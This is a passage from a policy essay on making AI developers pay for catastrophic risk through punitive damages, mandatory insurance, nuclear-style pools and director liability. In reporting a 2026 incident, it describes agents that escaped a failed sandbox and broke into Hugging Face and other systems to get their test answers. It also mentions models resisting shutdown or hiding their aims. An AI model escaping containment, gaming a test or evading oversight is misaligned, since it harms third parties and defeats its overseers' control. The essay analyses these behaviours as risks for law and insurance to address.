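Ordinary punitive damages also require malice or recklessness, meaning that the defendant intended harm or at least disregarded a serious danger. Courts award these damages partly to express society's disapproval, and it seems unfair to condemn a company that took reasonable care. A careful developer under strict liability would therefore owe compensation but no punitive damages. Weil instead sees the main purpose of punitive damages as making up for what compensation fails to deter. If a careful developer leaves a 1-in-100,000 risk of a $10 trillion loss, other people still bear an expected cost of $100 million.

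State courts could drop the malice requirement themselves and let juries count harm that never happened. They could also take a broad view of foreseeability. A developer can foresee that a misaligned system, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, might hurt people, even without foreseeing exactly how. Weil told Filan that courts were unlikely to abandon the malice requirement. He said they had not adopted a similar argument from Polinsky and Shavell, even though those two were far more prestigious than he was.

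A legislature could change the rule for AI alone and announce it before anyone was hurt. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional difficulty, because developers would know in advance what they could owe. That notice would help under *Gore*, where the Court objected that BMW had no fair notice of so severe a penalty, but it would help less with the rule in *Philip Morris*.

Weil also proposes that legislatures send part of each award to an AI safety fund. Otherwise, a company that lost $50 million might collect $10 billion. Indiana already takes three-quarters of punitive awards for the state.

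Another change would be to award damages for what a life was worth to the person who died. Most states let the family sue for its own losses, but nobody can sue for the value of the life to the deceased. Weil points out that, taken literally, this means the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. He doubts that judges would be so literal, but damages for smaller disasters would still be too low. A statute could fix this as well, though he concedes that legislatures almost always reduce liability when they reform tort law.

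### Putting a number on the risk

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts to improvise their estimates of these risks and reach widely different answers. Developers might then decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety work. Weil replies that juries already set damages for pain and suffering after hearing rival experts. He thinks juries' errors matter little unless they are skewed in one direction, since a developer responds to the average award it expects.

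Mistakes about tiny probabilities don't cancel out so easily. Suppose the right figure is 1 in 100,000, but half of juries would say 1 in 10,000 and the other half 1 in a million. Each jury is wrong by a factor of ten. If the correct award is $10 billion, the first group would award $100 billion and the second $1 billion. The average would be about $50 billion, five times too much.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed limiting juries' discretion with a checklist of ways an AI system might become catastrophic. The more items an accident matched, the larger the punitive damages would be. Weil objects that many of the items are matters of degree and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. He would welcome a simpler formula than his own if its inputs were easier to estimate, but he doesn't think researchers have one yet.

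To estimate N, he wants AI safety researchers to examine particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model was capable of following it, and another the chance that a capable model would do so. If those chances were 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the route would have a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding up the expected harm from the routes they examine gives a minimum for N, because they will have missed some. The accident can help them choose which routes to study, but they must not raise a probability just because the accident happened, since the developer didn't have that information when it released the model.

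Such low failure rates are very hard to check. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100,000 trials, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be realistic enough that the model behaves as it would in real use.

Estimating the elasticities requires a different experiment. Suppose a developer spends $1 million on training that makes the clinical-trial system 20% less likely to deceive patients. Researchers would have to find out how much the same training reduced the risk of a catastrophe. They can't observe catastrophes, so they would need substitutes, such as how often the model resists being shut down. If the model deceived patients less but resisted shutdown as often as before, the elasticity would be low. Nobody knows how well such substitutes predict a disaster, so the experts on each side could defend very different figures. Weil accepts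 that the formula needs much more research, but argues that courts could already use a rough version of it.

### Warnings that developers remove or never get

A developer might get rid of small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. If a test shows that a model deceives people, its developer can cheaply train away that behaviour without fixing the underlying fault. Retraining the model from an earlier version costs more, and waiting for better safety methods could cost more still. Weil wants punitive damages to strengthen the case of people inside a company who argue for waiting.

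He relies on the formula to make the cheap fix unprofitable. As near misses become rarer, the award for each one rises, so the developer's expected punitive payment stays the same unless it eliminates near misses altogether. But this stops working much sooner than that, because the developer's assets limit what it can pay. For the developer with $50 billion:

| Chance of a near miss | Award the formula requires | Most the developer can pay | Expected payment |
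|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10bn | $10bn | $100m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100bn | $50bn | $50m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1tn | $50bn | $5m |

A developer that makes near misses 100 times rarer cuts its expected payment by 95% without making the catastrophe any less likely. Allocating punitive damages by elasticity doesn't solve this problem. Victims whose injuries resemble a catastrophe get a larger share, but a developer with no victims owes nothing.

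Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil answered that the scheme needs few near misses, perhaps none, as long as developers expect one. He said some dangerous systems would act too early and fail, and others would have goals so narrow that getting caught didn't matter to them. Even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different version might, so the developer would still have reason to be careful.

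That is a fair answer for developers that are unsure what their systems will do. But Weil concedes that developers will have too little reason to reduce risks that are unlikely to produce near misses. This may be the worst gap in the scheme, since a system that could hide its aims until nobody could stop it would be among the most dangerous.

Trout would close the gap by charging developers in advance. Each would pay the government a fee for every large training run, based on its risk. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would pay more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, a method designed to reward honesty. It could exclude a developer's own answer when calculating that developer's fee. The fee would apply even to systems that give no warning, but the experts would have less evidence than a jury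 because nothing would have gone wrong yet.

### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify

Soon after the break-in, Weil argued in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that courts should consider punitive damages in such cases. He acknowledged that the uninsurable risk may have been small, since the agents seemed to be trying only to get the answers to their test. But OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards and the sandbox had failed, so the agents' narrow aim was the only remaining barrier to greater harm.

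N would depend largely on what the agents would have done if the answers had been stored on a system where a break-in could do more harm. Researchers could run the same prototype in a simulated hospital network and see whether it shut down equipment to reach its goal. They would also need to know whether it could have caused a catastrophe. If it could not, N would be close to zero, even if the break-in was alarming.

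The elasticity is probably high, because a properly sealed test environment would also have contained agents with more ambitious aims. It would be lower if OpenAI could have prevented the break-in by correcting one setting, because that would have left the models just as ready to break into other people's computers. TechSpot reported that some security researchers blamed a misconfigured test environment.

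A court using the formula would also have to decide how likely such an incident was. Constantin reports that the complaint by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology lists a May attack on RubyGems, a software distribution service. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that California's complaint describes an OpenAI agent hacking into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. If OpenAI's tests were almost certain to injure someone, the punitive damages could be about equal to N, and OpenAI could probably pay them. The victims of the other incidents would be entitled to a share.

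To win punitive damages under current law, Hugging Face would have to show much more than carelessness. California, where OpenAI is based, requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a conscious disregard for other people's safety. An officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for the misconduct or approved it. The on-call staff who let the tests continue in June would probably not be senior enough. A court would want to know who decided to resume testing on 7 July, and what that person knew about the earlier incidents.

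Both lawsuits make allegations that would support such a claim. The advocacy group alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to Lotz (2026), *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. California's attorney general called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to Khaleej Times. OpenAI told reporters that it had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. That may be true, but a less severe break-in in May or June could have warned OpenAI if the company knew about it at the time.

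Even a successful claim under current law might not produce a large award. If Hugging Face proved losses of $5 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $45 million, less than half the value of the computing capacity its chief executive requested. Hugging Face has not sued, but California's case could still reveal who knew what before the break-in. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery might produce a fuller account, though much of the evidence could stay private if the parties settle.

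## Insurance and industry compensation pools

Weil's punitive damages would come only after a near miss, and perhaps years after it. If the law required developers to carry insurance before training or releasing a powerful model, they would start paying for the risk beforehand, through yearly premiums based on the insurer's estimate of the claims that might follow.

The insurer could also demand precautions, inspect the company's work and refuse cover. If insurance were mandatory, refusing cover would stop the release. In July 2026, for example, an insurer that heard about the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI service could have withheld cover for further hacking tests until OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI resumed testing two days later, so the insurer would have needed experts who could judge the danger almost immediately.

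### Premiums that follow the risk

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will pay for the accident. Economists call this moral hazard. In the earlier example, a $4 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. For simplicity, this section leaves out the insurer's own expenses.

| The company's position | Cost if it skips the precaution | Cost if it takes the precaution |
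|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, with enough assets to pay $1 billion | $20m | $4m + $10m = $14m |
| Uninsured, with $100 million in assets | $2m | $4m + $1m = $5m |
| Fully insured, at a premium equal to its own expected claims | $20m | $4m + $10m = $14m |
| Fully insured, at the same $15 million premium as everyone else | $15m | $4m + $15m = $19m |

Without insurance, the company with $100 million in assets skips the precaution because it can't lose more than it has. Compulsory insurance priced according to the company's own risk makes the precaution worth paying for. If every company pays the same premium, even a rich one skips it. The insurer might set that premium at $15 million, expecting half its customers to take the precaution. When none of them does, expected claims rise to $20 million per company and the premium rises too, but each company still saves $4 million by skipping the precaution.

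If an insurer can check whether a company has taken the precaution, it can set the premium accordingly or refuse cover without it. Otherwise, it has to make the company bear part of every loss, so that the company still has a financial reason to take the precaution. In this example, the company would have to bear $400 million of the $1 billion loss before the precaution paid for itself, which is four times what the smaller company owns.

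Some evidence from petrol stations suggests that premiums prevent more harm when they rise with risk. Michigan used to run a fund that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks, without charging more for riskier tanks. After the state ended it, owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in 2011 that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%.

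Insurers can set risk-based premiums most easily where mistakes are frequent enough to count. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026) proposes such premiums for companies that sell AI-generated legal advice, many of which could not pay for an error repeated across thousands of users. The insurer would keep measuring the system's accuracy and adjust the premium and the deductible, the part of each loss the company pays itself. An insurer covering catastrophes at a frontier developer would have too few events to set premiums this way.

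### The Price-Anderson Act

Nuclear power posed the same difficulty in the 1950s. American utilities would not build reactors without protection against ruinous claims, and private insurers would offer only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance, promised federal money for claims that exceeded it, and capped what an operator could owe. Congress later replaced most of the federal money with payments from the industry. In 2024 it extended the act to the end of 2065, as Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40 Year Extension for Price Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024) explains.

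The money for the public now comes in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | When they pay | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The operator's insurer | After any covered accident; the operator pays premiums every year | $500m per site |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all large reactors, equally for each reactor | Only if damage exceeds the first layer, in yearly instalments | Up to $158m per reactor, plus a possible 5% surcharge |
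| Anything above that | Nobody automatically | After Congress decides what to do | Not fixed |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 reactors in the second layer. Together the two layers provide $15.5 billion, or a little over $16 billion with the surcharge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average 2025 premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million, roughly 0.2% of the $500 million of coverage it buys.

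The act also channels the cost of an accident to the operator. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a meltdown, victims can sue the supplier, but the operator's cover pays. In most other countries with nuclear power, victims can sue only the operator. Channelling lets insurers commit their money to one policy for each site, rather than dividing it among the operator, the builder and dozens of suppliers who might face claims over the same accident. After a serious enough release of radiation, operators also give up some of their defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

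The scheme's largest American test was the March 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then in the first layer, so no other operator had to contribute. A pool of insurers paid the plant's operator $300 million under its property policy, more than four times what the public received.

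### Subsidy or mutual policing

Critics call the act a subsidy because operators pay for only part of the risk. They also object that the cap protects negligent operators, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Compensation for a disaster could easily exceed the cap. In 2016 Japan's government expected compensation for the Fukushima accident to reach ¥7.9 trillion, then about $70 billion and more than four times the American pool. Economists' estimates of what the cap is worth to operators differ widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it saved them about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million.

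One argument for pooling is that it gives companies a reason to care how well their competitors run their reactors. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.58 billion for a meltdown at a competitor's plant. However, it can't reduce its share by running its own reactors better.

The history gives only limited support to this argument. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that Congress added the retrospective payments in 1975, but operators created no effective body to police themselves until after Three Mile Island. Operators then realised that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer owned by its policyholders. NEIL insures only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to set premiums.

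By Trout's account, INPO once forced out the chief executive and the chief operating officer of a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the federal regulator, which, unlike INPO, could close the plant. Trout's evidence suggests that operators began policing each other because of inspections, premiums due in advance, fear for their reputations and a regulator with the power to close plants. They had already faced the prospect of sharing the cost of an accident for four years, and it had done little by itself.

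Nuclear operators also have more of their own property at risk than AI developers do. A meltdown destroys the operator's reactor, so an operator with no liability would still want to avoid one. A model that breaks into other people's computers may leave the developer's equipment undamaged. A cap on liability would therefore weaken a developer's incentive to prevent accidents more than it weakens a nuclear operator's.

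### When insurers make an industry safer

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though he says it did not fund his research. He asks whether companies would take too little care without insurance, and whether insurers would do anything about it. His evidence is mostly theory and case studies, and he doesn't estimate how much harm insurers would prevent.

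He expects insurance to help most with rare, very large accidents that injure strangers. Customers can stop buying a product that hurts them, which gives its maker a reason to improve it, but strangers don't have that influence. One of his examples, published in December 2025, is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face break-in seven months later was a much milder version of this.

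Whether an insurer then reduces the risk depends partly on how much it could lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Insurers also do more for a few large clients than for thousands of small ones, because each inspection costs about the same whatever the size of the policy. An insurer that covers the whole industry gains more from safety research, since no competitor can use the research to win its clients. American Nuclear Insurers, the only provider of the $500 million policies, employs nuclear engineers and charges more for plants that do badly in its inspections.

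Mutuals have the best record because their owners pay for the accidents, and most of the well-documented cases of insurers acting like regulators involve them. But ordinary insurers sometimes act this way too. American car insurers, for example, jointly paid for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. One study that Trout cites found that drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

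Insurers can do badly at reducing harm when avoiding liability is cheaper. Some have coached employers to escape discrimination suits without improving the workplace, and some cyber insurers have supported the practice, described earlier, of lawyers stopping investigators from writing reports. Strict liability makes such tactics less useful. It also avoids a problem that arises under negligence when one insurer covers every company. If courts judge care by industry practice, that insurer can keep claims down by keeping standards low, so it has less reason to pay for research that would raise them.

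Insurers must also think of a risk before they can charge for it. American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected in 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, so they had allowed for such events. But before September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport then had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover.

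Nuclear insurers estimated the risk of an accident more accurately than a government report did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the report had estimated once in 20,000. A later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. However, their policies capped what they would have to pay if they were wrong, so this is weaker evidence that they could have priced cover for a disaster of any size.

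Even if insurers price an industry's total risk accurately, they may still charge each company the flat premium in the table. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that cyber insurers have struggled to tell careful clients from careless ones, and that AI insurers will find it harder. Trout accepts much of this, but replies that insurers can still base premiums on the size of a company's operations, which would discourage excessive activity, and can require specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do with two-step login. Insurers of frontier AI could therefore probably slow a reckless expansion before they could tell which of two training methods was safer.

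### The market for AI insurance

Developers already carry ordinary business policies that may cover some AI harms. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if an agent gives a client bad information, and general liability insurance may pay if an AI system in a physical product injures someone. Few of these policies mention AI, but brokers generally expect them to cover most of the harms seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. If the wording is ambiguous, American courts tend to favour the policyholder.

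Insurers have begun to remove the ambiguity. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

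Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla and Trout's own employer sell separate policies for AI systems that perform badly or injure customers. Trout classes these as cover for small and medium product accidents. A policy covering a failure of critical infrastructure or a radiological disaster would be almost impossible to find. His conversations with insurers suggest that a frontier developer might get a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, more than 25 times the rate for a nuclear site. He expects most insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million.

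The developers' own policies are mostly private. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims. Very large technology companies often insure themselves through a subsidiary called a captive. The parent is in effect paying premiums to itself, though this may be a sensible way to manage money.

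### Mandates and mutuals

Requiring cover most clearly affects companies that could not otherwise pay. In 2001, Texas began requiring most oil and gas producers to buy bonds to cover the cost of plugging their wells. Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that about 6% of producers, mostly small companies with poor environmental records, left the business almost immediately. Pollution fell among those that remained.

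For the largest AI developers, however, an insurance mandate would do little about the judgment-proof problem. Trout estimates that any one company can get at most about $20 billion of insurance, which Alphabet or Microsoft could pay without help. The mandate would mainly help by giving someone outside the company the money and the motive to question its decisions, especially where its leaders underestimate the danger. Such leaders are also the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily.

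An insurance mandate could easily achieve little. If every company using AI had to buy $100 million of cover, Trout expects that insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to see what claims came in, while the biggest developers would use their captive insurers. He would instead require only frontier developers to buy cover, of at least about $2 billion each, for specified catastrophes. The policy could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons, and the insurer would need a high credit rating and could not be a captive.

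At an annual premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the first half of 2026. But insurers may not sell that much cover at any price. Trout thinks halting AI development because nobody will insure it would be a mistake. Someone who thinks a particular release is too dangerous might reply that the mandate is meant to stop such releases. However, insurers also refuse risks merely because they are unfamiliar, so their refusal would not show that the release was a bad idea.

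California law is another obstacle to Weil's version, because the state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that companies can't insure against punitive damages. A legislature that wanted insurers to price near-miss awards would have to change that rule.

Trout prefers a mutual insurer that the developers own together. If five developers shared one equally, a $2 billion claim against any of them would cost each $400 million, so all five would have a reason to inspect the others. A mutual could also pay for research that no developer would fund alone, like the earlier example of a $15 million project that would save three companies $10 million each. If the developers won't cooperate, Trout wants the government to require insurers to form a joint pool, which would charge more and probably do less research.

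AI developers that formed a mutual insurer would be reluctant to show competitors their unreleased models, and a mutual with five members might not survive two large claims. The members would also elect its board and might agree to be lenient with one another. An AI mutual would need an outside regulator to discourage this, like the one nuclear operators had.

### Strict, limited and exclusive liability

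In an earlier paper on the lessons of nuclear power, Trout argued that developers should be strictly liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, up to a legal cap, and that nobody else should be liable for them.

Strict liability fits well with insurance because it makes legal manoeuvring less profitable. Making developers exclusively liable would concentrate the available cover on a few companies, as channelling liability to operators does for nuclear reactors. But deployers, the companies that put a model to use, would lose their incentive to prevent harm. If a power company gave an AI agent control of its network without testing the agent, and this caused a blackout, the company would owe nothing, although it was in the best position to prevent the blackout.

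The cap is harder to justify. Trout expects a high enough cap to make little difference, because he thinks that beyond some point, larger bills don't make companies put more effort into safety. He may be right, but he doesn't estimate where that point is. For a developer with $50 billion in assets, a $20 billion cap reduces the most it can lose by 60%. A cap weakens deterrence less if legislators set it above everything the developer and its insurer could pay, but then it also does less to attract insurers.

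### Catastrophe bonds and public backstops

Investors could supply some of the money that insurers won't. In a catastrophe bond, investors put cash into a trust and receive interest from it, plus a yearly payment from the company that wants protection. If a specified disaster happens, the trust pays the company or its insurer, and the investors lose some or all of their money. Otherwise they get it back, usually after about three years. Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. In late 2023, four insurers sold bonds covering cyberattacks, worth $415 million in total.

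Suppose a developer sponsors a $500 million catastrophe bond and pays investors 6%, or $30 million a year. The payment makes the risk a present cost, but it is usually fixed when the bond is sold, so extra safety work in the second year saves the developer nothing until it needs a new bond. Investors who hold many different bonds also have little reason to inspect a laboratory. The contract could tie the yearly payment to an independent assessor's rating, which would help to the extent that people trusted the rating. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricane losses are largely unrelated to the stock market. An AI disaster could also cause technology shares to fall, so investors would probably demand a higher return.

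If a disaster causes more losses than private funds can cover, the government is likely to pay whether or not it has promised to, because voters would expect it to help the victims and perhaps to rescue a developer that the economy depended on. A developer that expects this gets free protection. The government could instead commit to covering these losses and charge developers for the protection. That commitment might also persuade private insurers to cover losses below the point where public cover begins.

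Such schemes have a mixed record. After insurers withdrew terrorism cover, Congress agreed in 2002 to share their losses from future attacks, and private cover became available again. But the government collects money from the industry only after an attack, at rates that take almost no account of risk. Trout cites evidence that this made insurers less careful than those in comparable schemes abroad. To avoid this flaw, he proposes charging a fee for each large training run based on its estimated danger.

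The federal flood insurance scheme charges in advance, but for decades many of its premiums were too low for the risk, and by 2025 it owed the Treasury more than $20 billion. Homeowners in flood zones lobby hard against premium increases. AI developers would have the same reason to lobby, and a government competing with other countries over AI might be glad to undercharge them.

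## Making directors and executives answerable

When an insurer or the government pays for an accident, the people who chose to take the risk usually lose nothing. The same is largely true when the company pays, because the money belongs to its shareholders. Separate rules can hold directors and executives personally accountable, and cases involving Boeing have tested most of them. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

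### Who pays when the company pays

Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 and left the rest of the project to the chief executive, James McNerney. McNerney had left by early 2016, more than two years before the first crash. His successor, Dennis Muilenburg, left in December 2019 with shares and pension benefits worth about $62 million. The crashes cost Boeing about $22.5 billion, according to *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022). Those who owned the shares at the time bore that loss.

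Executives usually own shares too, but rarely enough to change their decisions. Suppose the executive in charge of the release in the earlier example owns 0.1% of the company. The $4 million precaution saves the company $10 million in expected damages, a net gain of $6 million for the company but only $6,000 for her. If it also delays the release and costs her a $200,000 bonus, she is $194,000 better off skipping it. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, so an accident would have to cost her another $19.4 million for her to break even by taking it.

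### The duty of oversight

OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are all Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties. The duty of oversight requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, and to heed those reports. It comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after employees rewarded doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors, who settled without paying anything. In approving the settlement, Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try to make sure such reports reach them. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win on.

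Holding directors liable for poor oversight is difficult because the claimant has to prove bad faith. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. Either they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or they had one and deliberately ignored it. A board that sets up a poor system but honestly believes in it has not breached its duty of oversight.

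Directors rarely pay damages for carelessness alone. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies adopt exculpation clauses, which free directors from paying damages even for gross carelessness. The clauses can't cover bad faith or disloyalty. Claims that directors failed to oversee the company can still succeed, but only because Delaware treats a knowing failure to monitor as disloyalty.

For years judges dismissed most of these claims. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. The ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three customers died, and the company closed its factories for months and needed a rescue that heavily diluted existing shareholders' stakes, according to Mondaq (2019). Its board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The company had met some food regulations, but the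 court held that the directors still had to make a good-faith effort to monitor food safety themselves, because it was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) stresses that the facts were unusual.

### What Boeing's board did not monitor

Two years later, Boeing's shareholders made nearly the same allegations about aircraft. Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) let their main claim continue in *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She had to assume their well-supported allegations were true, and the case never went to trial.

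None of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general but concentrated on money and production. Employees could take safety concerns to an internal review board, but it did not report to the directors. According to three people present when the directors approved the 737 MAX, nobody asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design was safe.

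The new engines tended to push the aircraft's nose up, so Boeing added software that pushed it down. The software relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings. Boeing found in its own analysis that the result could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but it assumed that pilots would react within four. Boeing's lawyer told the court that he knew of nothing in the record showing that the board had heard of the software before the first crash.

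Muilenburg first wrote to the board about that crash a week after it happened. The directors held an optional call on 23 November 2018. In February 2019 they decided to postpone their own investigation, and the second aircraft crashed in March. In April, after regulators had grounded the fleet, the board set up a committee to oversee aircraft safety.

Zurn cited the directors' own words as evidence of bad faith. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that Medtronic, a medical device company, used to start every board meeting with product safety. Zurn took this as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing. Another director, David Calhoun, had told reporters that the board met "very, very quickly" after the first crash and considered grounding the aircraft. Zurn found that Calhoun knew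 his public claims were false.

Before filing their complaint, the shareholders had used a Delaware inspection law to obtain more than 630,000 pages of company records. Zurn inferred that if those pages contained no evidence in the directors' favour, none existed. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal advised boards to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders. Here the fear of a lawsuit encourages a company to write more down. But Collins's email, a sensible proposal, became evidence against him, and other directors may now make such proposals by telephone. In 2025 Delaware narrowed the inspection law, mostly to formal board papers, so shareholders may no longer see such emails before they sue.

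### A settlement that cost the directors nothing

Boeing's directors agreed to settle for $237.5 million in November 2021. Under the agreement, quoted by The D&O Diary (2021), only the insurers had to pay. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) explains that the money went to Boeing itself. This was a derivative suit, in which shareholders pursue a claim that belongs to the company. Before lawyers' fees, the sum was about 1% of what the crashes had cost. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and an ombudsman to hear employees' concerns.

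Delaware generally doesn't let a company pay a derivative judgment for its directors, because the company would be compensating itself with its own money. But the company may buy insurance that pays for them. Such policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing only after a court has made a final ruling that it happened. Directors and shareholders therefore both have a strong reason to settle before a ruling that could end the coverage.

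Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched for cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies had paid damages or legal costs with their own money, and found 13. In one of them, a dozen former WorldCom directors paid about $25 million. On this record, outside directors have little reason to fear losing their savings, though they may still fear the publicity and years of litigation.

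### Taking back executives' pay

Executives are paid much more than outside directors, so they have more to lose. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a company's chief executive and chief financial officer may have to return a year's bonuses and profits on share sales if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. This applies even if the misconduct was not their own. Maynard Jenkins, who had run the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011, although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud. Only the SEC can enforce the section, and it has seldom done so.

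Since late 2023, the SEC's Rule 10D-1 has required listed companies to have a policy for recovering executives' bonuses. If a company corrects its accounts, it must take back any bonus from the previous three years that an executive would not have earned on the correct figures, even if the executive was not at fault. The company may not reimburse the executive.

Both rules apply only when a company corrects its accounts. A developer could lose control of thousands of agents without any error in its accounts, so its executives would forfeit nothing under either rule. Anthropic must now have a recovery policy because it is a listed company, but the policy need not mention safety.

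A board can go further, as Wells Fargo's did. In 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million because employees had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission. The bank did not have to correct its financial statements, but its board still took back about $69 million from the chief executive, John Stumpf, and $67 million from Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. Much of this was stock that the bank had promised but not yet handed over, and cancelling such stock is far easier than recovering money already spent. Each lost more than three times the $19.4 million that would have changed the decision in the earlier example. But the board acted only after a public outcry, although the bank had received complaints about sales practices for years. Boeing's board, by contrast, let Muilenburg keep stock he had not yet earned, and Zurn dismissed the shareholders' challenge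 to that decision.

An AI developer could hold back half of each senior executive's bonus for five years and cancel it after a serious loss of control. If only a catastrophe cancelled the bonus, the chance would be too small to matter to most executives, but if any incident did, they would have a reason to hide incidents. The developer could avoid both problems by cancelling bonuses for failing to report an incident or for restarting a system before anyone had explained the failure. The rule on restarts would have given somebody at OpenAI a reason to hesitate before resuming tests on 7 July.

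### Convicting an executive who did not know

American food and drug law has a harsher rule, the responsible-officer doctrine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, who had been fined $250. Inspectors had found rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in a Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Baltimore warehouse still had them in 1972. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. The Court held that an executive commits this offence if he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. He has a defence if he was powerless to prevent it.

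Recent sentences have been heavier. After eggs from an Iowa company caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010, a judge sentenced the company's owner and his son, the chief operating officer, to three months in prison each. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Prosecutors charged Blue Bell's former president with felonies over the listeria outbreak, but the jury could not agree. In 2023 he pleaded guilty to a responsible-officer misdemeanour and paid a $100,000 fine. The outcome shows that prosecutors like the offence because they don't have to prove what the executive knew.

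No American statute creates a similar offence for AI developers. California's SB 53 penalises companies rather than their executives, and Hawley and Murphy's bill approaches criminal liability through the hacking law. A responsible-officer offence would remove the problem of intent that Ohm described to the senators. Like Park, whoever at OpenAI approved the restart had a recent warning and relied on a repair that did not solve the problem.

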